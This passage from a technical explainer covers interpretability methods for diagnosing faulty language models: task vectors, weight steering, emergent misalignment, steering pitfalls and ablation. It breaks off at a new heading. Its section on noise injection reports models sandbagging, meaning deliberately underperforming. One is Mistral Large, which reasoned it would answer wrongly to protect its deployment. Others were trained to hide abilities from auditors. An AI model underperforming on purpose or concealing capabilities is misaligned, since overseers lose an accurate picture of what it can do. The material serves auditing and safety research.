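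The first training may leave behind much less than an intact ability. In Huang and colleagues' theory, it changes which words the model would use in an aligned or misaligned answer, even if the model rarely gives that kind of answer. Training on the same data a second time therefore has a stronger effect. What a short fine-tune shows also depends on the type of behaviour. A few hundred examples could teach a model from scratch to refuse certain requests, but they would be very unlikely to teach it advanced mathematics. If a short fine-tune makes a model solve many new and difficult problems, the model probably had most of the ability already.

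Investigators can also use relearning speed to test whether re-alignment has removed a fault. They train the re-aligned model and a model that was never misaligned on the same harmful data, and compare how quickly each becomes misaligned. Huang and colleagues report that only a few steps of harmful training brought the misaligned behaviour back in their re-aligned models. This agrees with what Rao and colleagues found after matching answer lengths, and contradicts the apparent immunity they saw before.

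## What can be learned by editing the weights or adding noise to them?

Glass and colleagues compared two changes to a model's weights to find out whether the second had undone the first. An investigator can also use such a change as a tool. Let $\theta_{\text{before}}$ be all of a model's weights before a fine-tune and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ the same weights afterwards. The difference is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

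The investigator can scale $\tau$, subtract it, keep only the part in certain layers, or add it to another model with the same architecture.

Suppose a model has two layers with two weights each. Fine-tuning changes the first layer's weights from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and the second layer's from (0, 3) to (2, 2), so $\tau$ is (1, 0) in the first layer and (2, −1) in the second.

| Edit | First layer | Second layer |
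|---|---|---|
| Add half of $\tau$ to the original | (2.5, 1) | (1, 2.5) |
| Subtract $\tau$ from the original | (1, 1) | (−2, 4) |
| Add only the second layer's part to the original | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Add $\tau$ to another model whose weights are all 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

Subtracting all of $\tau$, the change in weights from fine-tuning, restores the original model, so the investigator learns nothing from it. Adding or subtracting only part of $\tau$ is more useful. For example, if adding only the second layer's part to the original model produces the fault, the changes in the first layer were not needed for it.

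### Task vectors and grafts

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called $\tau$, the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, a task vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original model's weights lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the edited model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Using a random vector of the same size in each layer had no effect on toxicity.

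The original GPT-2 had never been fine-tuned on those comments, so its toxicity came from pretraining. Subtracting what the model learned from one dataset thus reduced a fault it had learned from another. A successful subtraction shows that the two datasets affected the model in related ways, but it can't identify which one caused the fault.

Soon afterwards, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest part of $\tau$ that still worked. They called the method grafting:

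$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \gamma \odot \tau$$

Here $\gamma$ is a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that keeps its original value. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. In the example, the mask (0, 0), (1, 0) gives the weights (2, 1) and (2, 3). The team optimised the mask to keep the grafted model's error low.

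In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, grafting about 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on text classification tasks. Grafting the same number of weights, but choosing those that had changed most, worked much worse. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the change in an SAE feature's activity poorly predicted its effect. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) used a different search method and got similar results to the grafting work on twelve language tasks, so the finding does not depend on one way of choosing the weights.

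Whether small grafts work depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used a simple optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). When they switched to AdamW, a standard choice for language models, small grafts worked only if training also penalised the total movement of the weights. A failed search for a small graft may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the behaviour. A successful search shows that the chosen changes are sufficient, but other changes in $\tau$ might have been too.

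### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

A single task vector includes everything the model learned from the data, such as the format and length of the answers. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) compared two models to find the weights associated with a stereotype, then moved those weights toward or away from their values in a reference model. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, applied a contrast to the whole update. They made two small fine-tunes of the same model, one that taught a behaviour and one that taught its opposite, and subtracted one change from the other:

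$$w = \tau^+ - \tau^-$$

Suppose the earlier $\tau$, (1, 0) and (2, −1), came from training on sycophantic answers, and training on blunt answers in the same format gave (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The contrast is the first minus the second, which is (0, 0) and (4, −2). The first layer's change cancels because both fine-tunes share it. A difference of means works the same way, but with activations instead of weights.

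Fierro and Roger used such directions to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. In situations unlike the training examples, weight steering could often change behavior more than activation steering could before damaging the model's general abilities. It also partly reversed side effects of fine-tuning on a particular task, including sycophancy and a loss of refusals, without losing the gains on that task.

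In their experiment most relevant to diagnosis, they compared new fine-tuning updates with an "evil" weight direction made by the same method. They report preliminary evidence that greater similarity can indicate emergent misalignment. Because the comparison needs no test questions, in principle it could detect misalignment that appears only with an unusual prompt, such as Dubiński and colleagues' request for an answer formatted as a Python string.

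These similarities need to be compared with a control, which is the evil direction's similarity to the update from a harmless fine-tune with the same format, length and subject. The cosine between two random vectors of 7 billion numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√7,000,000,000, or 0.00001. Even a cosine of 0.01 would therefore be far beyond chance, but it might only mean that both updates came from training on chats. The direction may also miss faults unlike the ones used to build it.

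### Why training chose general misalignment

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad medical advice and behaving normally otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why it usually becomes misaligned more broadly. They first showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a penalty to the training loss for changing the model's predictions on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved much as before.

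They could then compare the narrow and general solutions in two ways. Efficiency is how low a solution brings the training loss for a weight change of a given size. Stability is how little the loss rises when the experimenter adds random noise to the solution. For noise $\varepsilon$, this rise is

$$L(\theta_{\text{before}} + \tau + \varepsilon) - L(\theta_{\text{before}} + \tau)$$

The general solution was more efficient and more stable. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already given it a larger role.

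A simplified calculation shows why efficiency matters. Suppose that the bad advice is most probable when some internal reading reaches 3. A weight change of size $u$ along the general direction raises the reading by $3u$, while a change of size $n$ along the narrow direction raises it by only $n$. Let the training loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 3u - n)^2$$

Both $u$ = 1, $n$ = 0 and $u$ = 0, $n$ = 3 fit the data perfectly. But the loss is three times as steep along $u$, the general direction, so ordinary gradient descent starting from zero moves three times as far that way. It stops at $u$ = 0.9 and $n$ = 0.3, where $u$ supplies 2.7 of the 3 units. Gradient descent favours the general solution only because the same weight change has more effect along $u$, and a strong enough penalty on $u$ would force the model to use $n$ instead.

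Stability could also matter because training on small batches of examples makes each update slightly random, and a solution that only works with precise weights is harder to reach and keep.

On this account, the bad advice taught the model to misbehave, but how far the misbehaviour spread depended on what the model had learned earlier and on the absence of a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on misalignment features had a similar effect by raising the loss of the general solution.

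The measurements fit the explanation but don't fully test it, because the general solution could be more efficient and models could still learn it for some other reason. The open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent emergent misalignment offer a further test. If efficiency and stability determine which solution a model learns, the general solution should have a smaller advantage in those models, or none.

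### Adding random noise to the whole model

Investigators can also use noise when they have only one model and no fine-tune to compare it with. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used it to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Random changes to the weights normally make a model worse. The researchers reasoned that sandbagging requires some extra mechanism, which noise will sometimes break while leaving much of the underlying ability intact. A score that rises with noise would then be a sign of sandbagging.

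They added random noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, each with five sets of random numbers. For each model they computed an improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. The table shows some of the results. In the first three rows, a prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The fourth model was password-locked, and the fifth was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic.

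| Model | Test | Ratio when trying to do well | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | School science | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | School maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The largest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is not enough to show whether noise restored the model's ability or left it guessing. A score can't exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, while guessing on a test with four options would give about 25%. Noise that only stopped the model from following the instruction to answer incorrectly, and left it guessing, would therefore multiply its score by more than 2.5.

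Guessing doesn't explain the maths results, because those questions aren't multiple choice. Mistral Large is also the most realistic case, since nobody told it to do badly. Its accuracy on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy versions. The original model wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to protect its deployment, and these two versions no longer mentioned the note.

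*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested noise on two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that a separate team had trained to hide their abilities from auditors. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much from task to task that the two groups overlapped heavily. Models that had been prompted to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2.

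Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can sometimes reveal that a model could do better, but it is unreliable and can't distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to show an ability. They ran this test after the audit, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so an auditor without that knowledge would probably do worse. The red team had trained one of the two models to imitate a weaker model's outputs closely. This training may have spread the underperformance through the weights more than a prompt does. However, the password-locked models in the 2024 study had also been trained to underperform, and they responded strongly to noise.

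The method assumes that the mechanism hiding an ability is more fragile than the ability itself. A rise in score is informative only if this is true, and the investigator can't know that in advance for an unfamiliar model. If noise has no effect, the model may lack the ability or may be hiding it robustly. Tice and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on harder tasks, where noise could damage the ability first.

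### When a weight edit is equivalent to an activation shift

Some weight edits and activation shifts are exactly the same. Many layers add a constant vector, called a bias, to their output. Adding $v$ to that bias has the same effect as steering with $v$ at that point on every token. Most other weight edits have an effect that depends on the input. The simplest is a rank-1 edit, which changes a matrix $W$ to $W + b\,a^\top$ and so changes its output for input $h$ by

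$$(b\,a^\top)h = (a \cdot h)\,b$$

This always adds a multiple of $b$, but the multiple varies with $h$. It matches a fixed steering vector only if $a \cdot h$ is the same for every token.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how the two kinds of change compare inside an MLP. They used the three-matrix design of most current models, but a version with two matrices shows the main point. Let the output be $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and let $m = \phi(W_1 h)$. For small changes, steering the input by $\Delta h$ changes the output by about

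$$W_2\big[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (W_1\,\Delta h)\big]$$

and changing the weights changes it by about

$$W_2\big[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (\Delta W_1\,h)\big] + \Delta W_2\,m$$

The bracketed terms have the same form, so steering can reproduce a change to $W_1$ if $W_1\,\Delta h$ equals $\Delta W_1\,h$. The required $\Delta h$ depends on $h$, and an exact solution may not exist because $W_1$ usually has many more rows than columns. The last term has no counterpart in the steering formula, so steering before the MLP generally can't reproduce the effect of changing its output matrix. Steering after the MLP can add that effect directly.

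Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, after the layer has added the MLP's output back to the residual stream, because this also captures changes to attention. But weight edits and steering can still do different things there. For example, suppose a layer outputs $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A weight edit can triple the ReLU part without changing the $x$ that bypasses it, whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum.

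| Intervention | Output for $x$ = −2 | Output for $x$ = 1 | Output for $x$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Triple the ReLU part (weight edit) | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| Add 4 to the output (fixed steering) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Double the output (steering that depends on the activation) | −4 | 4 | 8 |

All three interventions give 8 when $x$ is 2, but only the weight edit leaves the output for −2 unchanged. An investigator who tested only $x = 2$ would think the three were equivalent.

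Steering can come close to the accuracy of fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained small adapters that shift the residual stream after every layer by an amount that depends on the activation. On six tests of reasoning and comprehension, in four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. With one fixed vector trained for each layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the steered and fine-tuned models work in the same way. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) also cautions that changing a model's behaviour doesn't mean the intervention has captured the reasoning behind it.

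Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, converted weight edits into steering vectors directly. They multiplied a LoRA update by a number $s$, measured how quickly the activations at one layer changed as $s$ rose from zero, and averaged this rate over many prompts:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h(x_i, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

The result loses information because it treats the activation as changing linearly with $s$, which becomes less accurate for larger edits, and because averaging discards differences between prompts. The researchers tested the vectors on three styles of writing, alone and in combination, in three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the outputs had the intended style.

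| Intervention | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA updates added to the weights in all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Vectors derived from LoRA updates, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

The first two rows differ in both the number of layers and the type of intervention, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much is lost in the conversion. The last two are a fairer comparison, though most of the difference comes from one of the three models. The result for analogies matters most for diagnosis. Contrastive activation addition almost never produced analogies, but the LoRA update readily did, so an investigator who relied on the steering test could have wrongly concluded that the models had no internal means of producing them.

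The choice of probe should depend on how the fault varies with the input. A fixed vector is quick to test and easy to remove, and it suits a fault that appears on nearly every prompt. It is a poor model of a fault with a trigger, because it is applied at the same strength whether or not the trigger is present. A weight difference preserves the fault's dependence on the trigger, and applying it only to certain layers can help show where training made the change.

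Before steering, an investigator who has the model from before and after the fine-tune can check whether the fine-tune changed the activations in about the same way on every prompt. They can run both models on the same varied prompts, with and without any suspected trigger, and subtract one model's activations from the other's for each prompt. If the differences are nearly the same across prompts, a fixed vector is a reasonable approximation of the change. If they vary widely, their average may miss what produces the fault, as may have happened with Cao and colleagues' steering vectors.

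## Why can a direction control a behaviour without being its cause?

If a direction induces a fault in a healthy model, it is sufficient for the behaviour, but the model with the original fault may produce that behaviour in another way. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and no single check rules out all of them.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

An added vector can put the residual stream into a state that the model never enters on its own. The later layers learned only from states that real text produces, so they may respond to a new state with computations that play no part in ordinary use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and examines three common methods: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and distributed alignment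 search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. All three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

Even values from real runs can combine into a state the model would not produce itself. Suppose a model's activations for one kind of prompt fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. If an investigator combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

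Divergence is harmless if it does not affect the later layers' computation. For example, if the next matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ has no effect because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Divergence becomes harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural activations. Grant and colleagues demonstrate the harmful case with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three hidden units is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the steering vector is the mean activation for class A minus the mean for class B.

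| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B activations into A, so it passes the sufficiency test. But in the first case, the change depends entirely on unit 3, which no natural input activates.

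Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by projecting the altered activation back into the region between the natural A activations. This cancels the effect in the first case, which they take to confirm that divergence caused it. But the projection moves both altered activations to the midpoint of the two natural ones, where the total is zero. It therefore also cancels the effect in the second case, which used only unit 1, as one of the natural A activations does. The midpoint between two natural states can be a state the model never enters.

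A hidden pathway can also change how the model responds to other parts of the prompt. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1.25 before the network chooses a third class. After the intervention, it only has to exceed 0.75. A test with a weak context signal would not reveal this change, so investigators should repeat steering experiments on varied prompts.

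The main remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is a penalty for use when training a direction:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon L_{\text{CL}}$$

The second term keeps each altered activation close to the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, it cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to a related task. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and hidden pathways may still remain.

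### Choosing strengths and comparison vectors

Investigators can reduce the risk of mistaking control for cause by basing a fixed steering vector's strength on real runs. They measure the faulty model's activation along the direction and raise the healthy model's activation only to that level. If the behaviour appears only at higher strengths, as it did when Cao and colleagues steered the first 16 layers, the direction may not be what normally causes it in the faulty model.

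*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

This makes experiments on different models comparable, because activations tend to be longer in larger models. Plain addition changes both the length and the direction of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares addition with methods that keep the length fixed, which can help separate the two effects.

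Testing a vector at a range of strengths can reveal what else it contains. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector meant to produce analogies made models repeat the word "Imagine" endlessly at strengths above 2. The direction that makes the model output this word accounted for about 10% of the vector's length in a Gemma model and 8% in a Llama model. Removing it and similar word directions stopped the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%. The original and edited vectors performed similarly at strengths of 0.5 to 1, so a test at one moderate strength would have missed the problem.

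The usual control is random vectors of equal length, but these can't rule out a hidden pathway because it may respond only to particular vectors. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* therefore also uses a direction for a competing concept as a control. If a direction represents Paris, adding it should make words for Paris more probable relative to words for Tokyo. Adding a Tokyo direction should do the reverse, and adding random directions should do neither.

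### The subspace illusion

Patching seems safer than adding an arbitrary amount, because the reading comes from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can still mislead. To copy the reading along a direction $v$ of length one from prompt A into prompt B, the investigator computes

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

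Suppose an MLP's activation has two numbers. The first is 4 on a prompt that triggers a fault and 0 on an ordinary prompt, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. The fault comes from another part of the model, which contributes 2 on the triggering prompt and 0 on the ordinary one. The model misbehaves when this contribution plus the MLP's second number exceeds 1.

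| What the investigator copies from the other prompt | Ordinary prompt | Faulty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0), total 0 | (4, 0), total 2 |
| The first number | (4, 0), total 0 | (0, 0), total 2 |
| The second number | (0, 0), total 0 | (4, 0), total 2 |
| Both numbers | (4, 0), total 0 | (0, 0), total 2 |
| The reading along (1/√2, 1/√2) | (2, 2), total 2 | (2, −2), total 0 |

Copying the reading along the diagonal from one prompt to the other induces the fault on the ordinary prompt and repairs it on the faulty one, although this MLP normally contributes nothing to the fault. The readings differ between prompts because of the first number, but the patch affects the output because it changes the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first part of such a direction disconnected and the second dormant. Copying both numbers has no effect, because the first doesn't affect the output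 and the second is the same on both prompts. Patching the whole component can therefore reveal that the direction doesn't normally cause the fault.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. They still used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names, and they found another in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the other name on average.

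| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the direction's effect. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must map at least three quarters of its input dimensions to zero. For the residual stream, the team defined the disconnected part as the part that can't be read by three attention heads that help choose the name. Removing it made little difference.

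The team still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions can exist even when the MLP has learned nothing relevant. The same problem affects rank-1 weight edits. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that an edit to a factual answer could work through a dormant route, which would explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store.

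Unlike patching, steering doesn't need the disconnected part. In the example, adding (0, 2) to the ordinary activation would induce the fault directly. An investigator should therefore check whether the part of a steering vector that affects the output is active when the faulty model misbehaves without steering.

### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. If so, a direction is not necessarily illusory just because it loses its effect when that part is removed.

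The example in the reply is a toy network from the original paper. The network copies an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), should pass any reasonable test. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying from an input of 5 into an input of 1 with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

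The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length gives the full output of 5. The connected part of (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction Makelov and colleagues constructed to be illusory, gives the same result when rescaled, because the toy network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part. The example supports the reply's general point that this check can't always tell real directions from illusory ones, but it doesn't show that the check would reject the real direction.

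In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the preference measure can mislead. If the probability of one of two answers falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a drop of about 50%, though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

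The original experiments on facts trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. The reply points out that such a direction may force one answer and fail on any other pair. The objection is fair for these experiments, but the name-order experiments used separate test sentences with new names and places.

Both sides agree on much of what happens inside the model. In the reply's repeat of the name-order experiment, patching succeeded in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The reply also predicts that many MLPs contain directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and patching one would stop them cancelling. They consider this unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

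Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, later classified changes along dormant directions as a form of divergence. The dispute is now mainly about whether to call these directions illusions. For diagnosis, it matters more whether the faulty model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token passes through it. They also recommend finding out which components write to the direction and read from it.

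### Many directions with the same effect

A vector that avoids these problems still need not be the only one that works. For a small enough push, adding $\alpha v$ changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each score depends on each number in the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. For example, suppose the output depends only on the first of three numbers. The vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 1/26. That is about 0.04, as low as the similarity Soligo and colleagues found between a rank-1 adapter's vector and the misalignment direction.

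*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector. The proof covers only steering small enough for a linear approximation of the later layers, $J$, to hold. It also needs a vector $v_0$ that those layers ignore on every prompt. Such a vector may not exist in practice, because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore.

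The experiments are more relevant to practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But if the steering vector was much longer than that, adding the random vector barely changed it.

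In one comparison, difference-of-means vectors and vectors that follow the direction of greatest variation in the activations had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trait-score differences compare the steered texts only with each other, so small differences could also mean that one or both vectors had little effect.

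Vectors with similar trait scores did not produce identical outputs. In another test, the added perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. It changed the next-token scores by 85 to 105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and by 54 to 84% as much in Llama, so it clearly affected the later layers. The result is better evidence that different vectors can look alike on a coarse measure of one trait than that they are indistinguishable. Measuring more of the output, on more kinds of prompt, should distinguish some of them.

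Venkatesh and Kurapath supported the claim that the models ignore most directions by estimating that the activations vary substantially in only 57 to 139 directions. But they used 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 199 directions of variation in any model. More importantly, a direction along which activations don't vary could be dormant rather than ignored, like the second number in the MLP example.

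Other studies also found several working vectors for one purpose. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that made a model treat a codename as the thing it stood for, such as "City 12345" for London. Vectors from training runs that differed only in their random seed had low similarity to each other and to the difference between the activations for the real name and the codename. That difference also worked well as a vector in early layers. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from prompts written in seven ways. All seven ways produced vectors that worked on average, but these vectors often pointed in different directions.

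A vector's label doesn't determine its direction. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computed two vectors by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. The first came from questions where the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers, and the second from questions where it assigned higher probability to the wrong ones. After projection, the two vectors pointed in opposing directions, although both were "correct minus wrong". Some vectors also steered more strongly mainly because they were longer, which is a reason to compare vectors of equal length.

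Comparing directions found by independent methods can help show whether a model normally uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues estimated the name-order direction in the residual stream in two ways. They trained one direction to change the output, and calculated the other as the direction that most affected the attention heads that choose the name. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They also found that the earlier heads known to carry this information write to the trained direction. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction than successful steering alone.

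### Apparent repair through damage

Steering away from a fault can lower its measured rate without correcting it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 misaligned and 70 aligned. Steering then garbles half of each group, leaving 15 misaligned answers, 35 aligned ones and 50 that make no sense. The misaligned share has fallen from 30% to 15% of all answers but is still 30% of coherent ones, so the steering has damaged the model without making it better aligned. Reporting both percentages and the number of incoherent answers would reveal this.

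Damage is harder to notice when the text stays fluent. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 study of social bias, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the aggregate measures did not show this. The study's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations vary along fewer distinct directions, so steering against one behaviour affects others too. If the finding holds more widely, it is a particular problem for diagnosis, because the faulty models investigators want to repair have usually been fine-tuned.

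The remedy is to score the target behaviour and its possible side effects separately. For bias, that means reporting changes in stereotyped, non-stereotyped and unrelated outputs instead of one combined score. For emergent misalignment, investigators could also test ordinary knowledge, refusals and the narrow task the model was fine-tuned on. An intervention that removes the broad misalignment without changing these other results is better evidence about what mediates the misalignment than one that lowers every score.

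### Stating what a causal claim assumes

All these problems arise when researchers infer a mechanism from an observed effect. The conditions that make this inference valid are called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these assumptions, as economists commonly do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. One assumption in patching is that the intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits. A large change in the output doesn't show that this assumption holds, because a dormant circuit could have produced the change.

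Claims about SAE features are based on the assumption that the SAE's dictionary contains the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Steering with a feature can show that it affects a behaviour, but can't show whether an SAE of another size would have divided the behaviour in the same way.

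Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether its claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

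In an audit of ten well-known papers in the field, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions partially and four not at all. Five treated a performance measure, such as the size of an intervention's effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three more did so in part. The papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

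A second audit, of 30 papers, again found no dedicated sections, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. It found that 19 of the papers substituted a performance measure for stated assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements between the coders, and 26 did under a looser rule. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

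## Why can removing a component mislead about where a behaviour comes from?

A behaviour can survive the removal of a component that normally produces it, and removing a component with no special connection to the behaviour can also stop it. Removal can mislead in these ways even though it interrupts behaviour the model already shows, and so seems safer than adding a direction, which can produce a fault through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

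### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever the activity along some direction exceeds 1, and two attention heads, A and B, each add 2.

| Heads removed | Activity | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Yes |
| A | 2 | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

An investigator who removed one head at a time would see no effect and might wrongly rule out both A and B. Removing heads in pairs would reveal them, but even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs, and larger groups can be redundant too. Removing many heads at once and putting them back one at a time takes fewer tests. The harmful advice would return when either A or B was put back.

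### Later layers can make up for the loss

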